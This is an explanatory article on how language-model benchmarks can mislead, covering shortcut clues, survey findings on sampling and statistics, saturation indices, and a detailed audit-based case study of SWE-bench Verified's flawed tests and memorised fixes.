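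A benchmark that looks varied can have the same problem. A reading test may have hundreds of passages, and a clustered standard error will account for differences between them. But if all the passages come from one website, the standard error won't account for differences between websites.

None of this matters if the source is the whole target population. Anglin makes this point about a classifier that researchers will use only on the people whose texts they already have. Learning those people's habits of speech then helps the classifier do its task. Likewise, a company that only wants to help candidates pass one exam board's tests can treat that board's questions as its target.

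### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern in a source that lets a model answer correctly without the skill the test is meant to measure. If the correct option on a tax exam is usually the longest, a candidate can beat chance without knowing any tax law. Clients don't supply a list of options with their enquiries, so this shortcut produces a within-group effect by raising accuracy on the exam but not on the enquiries.

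The best-known early example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers showed paid online workers photo captions. For each caption, the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to label the workers' sentences without the captions. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

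The classifier succeeded because the workers' habits left patterns in their sentences, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. To write a false sentence, workers often added a word such as "nobody" or "never". To write a true one, they replaced specific words with general ones, so "animal" and "outdoors" became clues. The researchers trace some of these habits to the instructions, which used a caption about dogs in a field and gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence.

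A later dataset, MultiNLI, used texts from many genres. The classifier scored 53.9% on genres in its training data and 52.3% on new ones, while always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. The clues were almost as useful on new genres, probably because workers were still writing sentences to similar instructions. A benchmark that draws on varied texts can still have a single source in the way its sentences are written.

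Gururangan and colleagues then divided SNLI's test items into "easy" ones, which the classifier got right without the caption, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. One full language-inference model scored 92.4% on the easy items, 69.4% on the hard ones and 84.7% overall. If the shares of easy and hard items had been reversed, the same accuracies would have given about 77% overall. The 69.4% is not a clean measure of the model's skill, because the hard items still contain clues. For example, removing false sentences that contain "no" leaves that word mostly in sentences with other labels, which creates a new clue. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) adds that models benefit from such clues when the test data resemble the training data, as they do in a benchmark's own test set.

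Shortcuts also exist in benchmarks for current language models. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to spot.

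Cleaning a benchmark may not remove its shortcuts. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag. Its makers checked that models shown only the answer options did worse on it than on HellaSwag. But a model that Chandak and colleagues trained to answer from the options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

These figures show that clues exist but don't measure how much models use them. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that also sees the question may not use the clues. Success without the question can even be legitimate, since, as *BenchMarker* (2026) points out, a model may infer the question from the options and then answer it. Its software therefore asks models to guess the missing question, and flags an item only if they pick the right option but guess the wrong question.

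De Silva and colleagues tested whether models relied on clues in their maintenance benchmark. A simple program that chose the option most similar in wording to the question beat 14 of 29 language models on a ten-option version, which suggested that shared words were giving answers away. The researchers then replaced words that appeared in both the fault condition and exactly one option with placeholders. Four leading models lost only about 2 points on average, so shared words explained little of their performance.

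The researchers saw a much larger effect when they reversed the comparisons in the fault conditions, so that "greater than" became "less than", and added the option "None of the above". The original answer was no longer correct, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" on more than 24% of these questions. The researchers conclude that models often recognise the general form of a rule without evaluating its conditions. Some of the effect may instead come from a tendency to avoid "None of the above", and this test can't separate the two causes.

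### When a narrow source understates performance

A benchmark with too many hard items has a negative mix effect. If 60% of its items are hard but only 20% of real cases are, a model with 90% accuracy on easy items and 30% on hard ones scores 54% on the benchmark and 78% on real cases. This can happen when benchmark makers seek out hard cases.

The same mix can also raise one model's score and lower another's. Compared with equal weighting, the large share of air handling questions in DiagnosticIQ raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 4 points but lowered that of Microsoft's Phi-4 by 3, from 50.5% to 47.5%. This widened the gap between the two models from 23 points to 30.

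A source can also leave out information that users would normally supply. When De Silva and colleagues removed the equipment description from each question, the accuracy of three models fell by 8.6% to 10.2%. A benchmark without these descriptions would understate how well the models do for technicians who provide them.

Mix and within-group effects can also cancel. Suppose the model that scored 54% on the hard benchmark gets 65% of easy real cases and 10% of hard ones right. With 80% easy cases, its accuracy in use is also 54%. The totals match because two 24-point errors offset each other. The benchmark would still mislead anyone who used it to decide which cases the model can handle.

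## How common these weaknesses are in published benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often real benchmarks share the weaknesses of the invented tax exam in the earlier examples. They reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to discard papers whose titles and abstracts did not seem to present a new benchmark for text or images. A team of 29 experts read the 522 that were left, rejected another 77, and answered a fixed list of questions about each of the rest.

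The automatic step may have missed some relevant papers. In a check on 50 randomly chosen papers, it kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of relevant papers it keeps is wide, from 57% to 98%, because the check included only nine of them.

### Where the items come from

Only 33.6% of the benchmarks relied on a single source. Their creators wrote new items by hand for 43.3%, reused items from existing benchmarks for 42.6%, took items from human exams or other existing material for 38.2%, and generated items with language models for 31.2%.

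The reviewers recorded kinds of source, so the 33.6% is hard to compare with the formulas in the previous section. A benchmark drawn from five exam boards could count as having one source, since all its items come from exams. A benchmark with one board's questions plus machine-written variations of them would count as having two, although the variations keep the board's topics and habits.

Either way, most benchmarks already have more than one source, so counting sources is not much of a quality check. The sources may share the same bias, or the makers may have combined them in proportions unlike those of the target population. It matters more how makers choose items from their sources, and the reviewers sorted this into four methods:

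| Method | How makers choose items | Only method used | Used at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Define a range of tasks and pick items to cover it | 17.5% | 55.2% |
| Criterion | Keep the items in a larger set that meet stated rules | 10.8% | 46.2% |
| Convenience | Take items that are easy to obtain | 12.3% | 27.0% or 39.3% |
| Random | Define a range of tasks and draw items from it at random | 7.0% | 17.1% |

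The table gives two figures for convenience sampling because the paper is inconsistent. Its results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it alongside other methods, for a total of 39.3%. Its recommendations give the total as 27.0%.

The 39.3% figure fits the other percentages better. The shares in the "only method used" column add up to 47.6%, so the remaining 52.4% of benchmarks should have used at least two methods each. Together, those benchmarks should account for at least 105 uses of a method per 100 benchmarks in the survey. Subtracting the third column from the fourth and adding up the results gives 110 such uses if the convenience total is 39.3%, but only 98 if it is 27.0%. The lower total would still be possible if the reviewers could not assign any of the four methods to at least 3.5% of the benchmarks.

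Even the random sampling counted in the 17.1% doesn't guarantee a representative benchmark. One of the survey's examples is a benchmark of academic writing whose makers randomly sampled informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Such a sample represents the material on the site, which may or may not resemble the writing that users will bring to a model.

Benchmark makers also need to know what they are sampling from. The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. If people disagree about what counts as "harmlessness", they will also disagree about which cases a test of it should include.

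No benchmark can cover everything. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe representativeness as a trade-off between completeness and cost, in which makers must choose which kinds of generalisation to test and which to assume. They suggest testing where people are mostly reliable and models often aren't, for example by adding digits to the numbers in a mathematics problem.

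Encouragingly, about 80% of the surveyed papers reported separate scores for subsets of their items, such as levels of difficulty. Where those subsets match differences that matter in practice, a buyer can reweight the scores to fit their own mix of cases.

### How makers compare models

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), which announced the survey, warns that reported differences between models could therefore be due to chance. Some surely are, but we can't tell how many from the 16.0% figure, because some differences are too large to need a statistical test.

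### How far to trust the percentages

Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their answers matched 68% of the time on average across 30 questions. They agreed much less about sampling methods. Reviewers could tick several methods for each paper, and on average 38% of the methods ticked by either reviewer were ticked by both. Bean and colleagues also calculated kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random answers. It averaged 0.52 over all the questions and was 0.56 for the kinds of source, but only 0.12 for sampling methods.

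Such errors don't cancel out when a practice is rare. If 10% of benchmarks used random sampling and reviewers misjudged one paper in ten, whether or not it used random sampling, the survey would report 18%. The sampling figures are best read as rough indications, and the convenience sampling figure is more uncertain than the contradiction in the paper suggests. The 16.0% for statistics may be more reliable, since it's usually clear whether a paper reports intervals or tests, but the agreement check did not include that question.

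The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist venues such as medical journals. Company researchers are still well represented, with 33 papers entirely from industry and 186 with authors from both industry and universities. Each paper counts equally, so a benchmark that nobody adopted has as much weight as one that every developer reports. The survey stops at 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

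These percentages also don't show how far off any score is. A convenience sample may happen to resemble its target population, and careful sampling doesn't rule out contamination. Measuring the error requires comparing benchmark results with performance on the cases the benchmark is meant to represent, which benchmark makers seldom do. The paper reports that 31.2% of articles included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but its detailed counts suggest that most of these were benchmarks the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting.

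### How often top models bunch together

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, most of them in regular use. They selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 model reports from major developers and had a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added widely cited benchmarks and some chosen to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests.

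For each benchmark they calculated a saturation index in four steps. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, serves as an example:

1. Take the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅. On MATH-500 these were 99.2% and 98.2%, a gap of 1 point.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap as √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m). This is the formula for two independent scores, except that m is the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. For 500 items, m is about 22 and the standard error is 3.4 points.
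3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get R, which is 0.30 here.
4. Calculate the index as e^(−R²), which gives 0.92.

The index is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models are tied, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Their example leaderboards list models from 2025, so the count has probably risen since.

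The count of 29 depends heavily on the square root in the second step. Akhtar and colleagues use it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate. But the square root makes most tests look far noisier than they are. The clustered standard errors in the previous section imply an effective sample size of about 1,030 for DROP and 2,900 for RACE-H, whereas the square roots of their sizes are 98 and 59. If the formula uses the full 500 items of MATH-500 instead of the square root, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which counts as low saturation.

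Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. When they used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, though most moved only to a neighbouring band. The benchmarks' ranking by saturation changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The ranking is therefore more dependable than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

The index can also be high for benchmarks that aren't saturated in the usual sense, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for a benchmark's ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The models may share a weakness that later ones will overcome, or the benchmark itself may limit scores, as happened on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software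 repair.

Saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid, as *EvalSafetyGap* notes. The best models may all score near the top of a sound test because they have mastered the task. A saturated tax benchmark could still give the accountants a fair idea of how many answers to check, but it wouldn't help them choose among the leading models.

### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues fitted a statistical model to see which features of a benchmark predict its index. Age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less saturated.

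Part of the link between benchmark size and saturation comes from the index's formula. R² is proportional to the square root of the number of items, so if a test becomes four times as long and every score stays the same, R² doubles and the index is squared. An index of 0.7 drops to 0.49, and the benchmark no longer counts as highly saturated. Larger tests do separate models better, and a measure of saturation should reflect that. But the link is not independent evidence that large benchmarks last longer. That would require checking whether the raw gaps between top models are wider on larger tests. Still, size does not explain most of the ranking. When Akhtar and colleagues removed it from the formula, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the original.

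The link with age has no such built-in cause, but it is weak when taken alone. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. With 60 benchmarks split into three age groups, a 12-point difference could easily be chance, and Akhtar and colleagues report that the trend was not statistically significant. The true effect could also be larger, because developers tend to drop tests that no longer separate their models, and benchmarks that had fallen out of use were less likely to qualify for the study.

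Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of tuning against a fixed test compress the scores. Their data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because old benchmarks differ from new ones in other ways. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, were 51.5 months old on average, compared with 30.9 months for the other 20. These problems may speed up saturation, or people may have had more time to find problems in older benchmarks.

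Age complicates other comparisons too. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though age differences between the groups make the size of any benefit uncertain. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

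Only four of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied kept their test items private, too few to establish whether privacy slows saturation. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and rejected the idea that public ones saturate faster, but a sample this small could have revealed only a very large difference. If two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of saturated private benchmarks would run from 15% to 85%, which is consistent with privacy slowing saturation a great deal or speeding it up.

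The index can't show whether keeping a benchmark private prevents inflated scores, because it compares models only with one another. If contamination raised each of the top five scores on a public benchmark by ten points, the gap between first and fifth place would not change.

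## A close look at one benchmark: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks that several groups have examined in detail. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of how well AI agents write code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

### How a task works

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project keeps its code in a repository, and users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a change to the code, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task in the original SWE-bench pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it and restores the code to its state before the fix.

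The model receives the text of the issue and the old code, which it must edit to resolve the issue. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the original fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch edits that break something else. A model solves the task only if its edit, called a patch, passes every test. The first set comes from the original pull request, whose author wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not every possible one.

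Models work on these tasks through a scaffold, a program that lets them open files, run commands and see the results. A score therefore describes a model and a scaffold together. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GPT-4o scores 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another.

### From 1,699 tasks to 500

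OpenAI created the Verified version because it thought the original benchmark understated what models could do. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers for each. They rated how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if even one reviewer found a severe problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. From these, it kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

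GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. If all the discarded tasks had been impossible, the score would have risen to about 50%, so GPT-4o must have been passing some of them, roughly 8% if the two samples are comparable. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too aggressive, but accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the rest.

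The filter also made the mix of tasks easier. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the 1,699 tasks they reviewed and 91% of the final 500. The benchmark includes only 45 of the roughly 377 longer tasks (12%), compared with about 34% of the shorter ones. A model that solves 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones would score about 76% with the new mix and 71% with the old one. The easier mix doesn't account for all of GPT-4o's gain, since OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length.

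### Twelve repositories that count as four

All 500 tasks come from 12 popular repositories written in the programming language Python. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, list how many come from each:

| Repository | Purpose | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Building websites | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | Symbolic mathematics | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | Software documentation | 44 | 8.8% |
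| Matplotlib | Charts | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 32 | 6.4% |
| Seven others | Various | 84 | 16.8% |

The five largest repositories supply 83.2% of the tasks. The effective number of repositories, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, measures this concentration. It would be 12 if all 12 repositories had equal shares. Here the squared shares add up to 0.258, of which Django contributes 0.213, so the effective number is about 3.9. A 10-point improvement on Django raises a model's overall score by 4.6 points, while the same improvement on scikit-learn raises it by only 0.6.

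This matters to anyone who reads the score as evidence about Python projects in general. When sources differ in size, the effective sample size cannot exceed the effective number of sources divided by r, the correlation between results on items from the same source. With r = 0.1, the 500 tasks are equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and a score of 80% has a standard error of 6.7 points instead of 1.8. Even with r = 0.02, they are equivalent to only about 140. These values of r are illustrative, since the right one depends on the model and on which other projects a reader has in mind.

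The tasks are also small and fairly old. Brand and Denain report that an estimated 39% take under 15 minutes to fix, 52% take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks take more than four hours. The original fixes changed an average of 5 lines of code in the shortest group and 14 in the next. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as reorganisations of existing code. The time estimates may be too low. When engineers tried four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, although four tasks are too few to generalise from.

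### Tests that reject correct fixes

Some faulty tasks remained despite the three reviewers. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved by mid-2025. Applying a strict standard, they judged 14 invalid because of unclear issues or unfair tests. If the same share of the other unsolved tasks is invalid, these invalid tasks make up about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved, at the same rate, raises the figure to 10%. They concluded that between 5% and 10% of all tasks were flawed.

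OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI judged that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible.

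In 49 of these tasks, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task from the code checker Pylint is to add support for type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For example, one SymPy task comes from a pull request that resolved three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks have other faults.

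OpenAI's 59.4% and Epoch's 5% to 10% have different denominators. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, where flaws are most likely. Its 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is still well above Epoch's range, and any flaws among the 362 tasks it didn't audit would add to that. OpenAI's audit was broader than Epoch's because it included tasks that a model sometimes solves, and its six engineers were likely to notice more than Epoch's two researchers. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation, because Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history.

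A smaller check by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found less of a problem. METR showed project maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers would have accepted a failed patch on only one of the 27 issues (95% Wilson interval: about 1% to 18%), though METR did not choose the patches at random. The result is also compatible with OpenAI's, because unfair tests lower a model's score only when its patch is otherwise good enough, and many of these patches may have been wrong anyway.

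### Memorised fixes

The issues, fixes and tests are all public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI warned of contamination when it released the benchmark. For the 2026 audit, it used its GPT-5 model to prompt three others about every task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the original fix and had up to 15 turns to try different approaches. One model rated how much the answers revealed about the task, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much.

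All three models had memorised at least some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django login issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the relevant code word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix and details of the issue. OpenAI gives examples but no count, so it's unclear how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised.

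Memory helps a model most when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a setting called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 and correctly predicted that the hidden tests would check for it.

The top scores are also what we would expect if models had memorised some of the fixes. In an April 2026 discussion on Hacker News, SWE-bench's co-creator Ofir Press put the best result at 93.9%. A model that solved every task except the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed would score 83.6%, so a model that scores 93.9% must pass at least 51 of the flawed tasks. Some of those passes may instead reflect skill, since a good programmer can guess a project's conventions, and the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

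*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports a test for memory in which two Claude models were given only the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. The models named every changed file in 63% to 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in only 8% to 19% of similar issues from two collections that mostly use other Python projects.

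That gap is too large to be chance, but memorisation isn't the only possible cause. A model may know how Django organises its files without having seen a particular fix. Fixes in the other collections may also involve more files, which would make naming all of them harder. When the researchers required only one correct file, the models succeeded on 71% to 73% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and on 30% to 45% of the tasks in the other collections.

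Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, separated a model's knowledge of a project from its knowledge of the benchmark. They paired each task with an issue from the same repository that was not in SWE-bench, matching on date, length and size of fix. They discarded every pair in which either issue named a file that the fix changed, as 32% of the benchmark issues did, which left 100 pairs. With three guesses per issue, GPT-4.1 scored 71% on the benchmark tasks and 61% on the others, a difference of 10 points (95% interval −3 to 23). The difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 7 points (−7 to 21).

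The same-repository comparison is consistent with memorised tasks having some effect or none. It suggests that familiarity with the projects explains much of the earlier gap, because both models did well on issues outside the benchmark. The two studies used different models, so the match is imperfect. The comparison issues were also public before GPT-4.1's training data ended, so it may have memorised some of them.

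An agent may not need to remember a fix if it can look it up. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 of the tasks, and seven led directly to the solution. Later versions of a repository also contain the fix. Epoch AI therefore blocks internet access and deletes the later history when it runs the benchmark, according to its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

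### Tests that accept wrong fixes

A patch can also pass the hidden tests without properly resolving the issue. Yu and colleagues looked for such patches among the 11,041 passing ones from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write additional tests, first for code that the fix affected but the original tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to catch any that still passed.

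The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and from first place to fifth.

These results depend on whether the new tests are fair. GPT-5 saw the original fix while writing them, so the tests could check for details of that fix that the issue doesn't require. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found this problem in 53, and revised or removed the tests responsible. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 (15%) and the average drop to 11.2 points. The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches and found an error in every one, most often faulty logic or a fix that missed some cases.

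Deciding what counts as an error can be difficult. In one of their examples, the stronger tests reject 25 patches that fail when a database password isn't text, such as a number. The original fix handles such passwords, but the issue as they describe it asked only for a different way of passing on the password. A strict reviewer would call these patches wrong, while a lenient one might say the issue didn't specify whether such passwords had to work.

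An earlier study, PatchDiff, shows how often such doubts arise. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews its results on 877 passing patches from three agents. Running all the developers' available tests, not just the ones the benchmark selects, showed that 68 (8%) were wrong. Automatic comparisons flagged 260 for behaving differently from the original fix. The PatchDiff researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

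Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong therefore vary widely. An earlier set of added tests, UTBoost, rejected only 1% of the 11,041 patches that Yu and colleagues used. A method may find few errors because it misses many, so the higher figures deserve more weight. But they also include more cases that reasonable reviewers would disagree about.

### What maintainers would merge

METR compared the test results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told who had written which patch.

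They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. METR treated this as the highest acceptance rate models could reasonably achieve and divided the models' rates by it. After this adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch still averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

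The 24-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, but that doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate, which is based on 47 human fixes. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 54% to 80%. Using those limits gives a gap of 15 to 29 points, so the overstatement is large even at the low end.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to resolve the issue or broke other code, and others because the code was badly written or didn't follow the project's standards. The benchmark's tests were never meant to judge style, so the second kind of rejection is not a failure of the tests. METR also stresses that the models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions or a round of feedback might make many of the rejected patches acceptable, and newer models may need less help.

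### Which way the errors push the score

| Flaw | Effect on the score | Evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests and incomplete issues | Lowers it | 5–10% of tasks (Brand and Denain) or at least 16% (OpenAI) |
| Memorised tasks and fixes | Raises it | Models from three companies recalled fixes; effect on scores unknown |
| Weak tests | Raises it | 1–20% of passing patches, depending on the method |
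| Short, clearly described tasks | Raises it, relative to wider programming work | 91% take under an hour, compared with 78% in the original SWE-bench |
| No review of code quality | Raises it, relative to what maintainers would merge | Part of a gap of about 24 points (METR) |

Adding these figures together would not give a corrected score, because some are shares of tasks, others are shares of patches, and the flaws overlap. For example, a maintainer would probably reject many of the patches that fail stronger tests.

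The net effect of these flaws on scores has changed as models have improved. In 2024, when GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks, unfair tests were a serious handicap, and the benchmark may well have understated its ability. A model that scores 93.9% can have lost at most 6.1 points to unfair tests. For the best current models, the remaining errors mostly raise the score.

### What a high score still shows

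Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that a near-perfect score would still be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. Such a model would let engineers spend their time on work the benchmark doesn't cover, such as designing systems and building new features. They also disagreed with critics who considered it cheating when an issue suggests its own solution, because real bug reports often do.

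The stronger tests give their argument some support. With the same simple scaffold, GPT-4o's score fell from 23.2% on the original tests to 16.8% on the stronger ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. The gap between them shrank from 51 points to 41, so weak tests can't explain most of the progress. Rankings were less stable near the top, where scores are close together. Among the 30 leading agents, the rank correlation between the old and new order was 0.82.

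But stronger tests don't rule out memorization, because a model that reproduces the original fix from its training data will pass them too. The benchmark scores are therefore the strongest evidence of real skill for a team whose project resembles Django or SymPy and whose issues are short and clear. A company with private code that no model has trained on has less reason to expect similar results.

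### How far one audit reaches

The audits leave no reasonable doubt that certain flaws exist. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions is unfair, however many other tasks are sound. But estimates of how common such flaws are depend on which tasks the auditors examined. As Wu and colleagues point out, OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, which is a good way to find flaws but not to measure how common they are. If none of the 362 unaudited tasks are flawed, the benchmark has 82 flawed tasks. If they are flawed at the same rate as the audited ones, it has 297. Reviewing a random 100 of the 362 would give their flaw rate to within about 10 percentage points.

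A model that recites a fix must have seen the answer, but it might have solved the task anyway. Measuring how much memorization raises the score requires comparable tasks that the model can't have seen.

One case also can't show how common these problems are elsewhere. Researchers chose SWE-bench Verified because it was famous, and its fame also gave model developers more reason to tune to it. But 93 software developers had already screened its tasks, which is more checking than most benchmarks get. Some evidence suggests that weak tests are a wider problem. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

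OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after finding similar faults (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Other developers kept using SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) says that Anthropic reported a score for Claude Opus 4.7 with a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorised. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't exclude the 82 tasks it considers flawed and recalculate scores.

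## Repeat tests with fresh and later questions

Anyone who doubts a benchmark score can write a second test using the original procedure, give it to the same models and compare the results. If a model's old score reflected its ability at the task, the new score should match, apart from sampling error.

A model's scores on the old and new items often differ. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divided the difference into three parts. The adaptivity gap arises because developers have fitted their models to the old items. The distribution gap arises because the new items differ systematically from the old ones, for instance by being harder. The rest is sampling error on the new items. Researchers can sometimes separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap by comparing scores across many models, but not from one model's two scores.

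### Rebuilding two image benchmarks

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Researchers had competed on the original benchmarks for almost a decade. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection the original came from. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions.

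Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain drops this large, because its margin on 10,000 photographs is about one point. The researchers estimated that the loss on ImageNet equals roughly five years of progress.

The models with the highest original scores generally lost less accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the drops came from a decade of tuning to the old test sets, the obvious explanation, later models should have lost more, because they had more of that tuning behind them.

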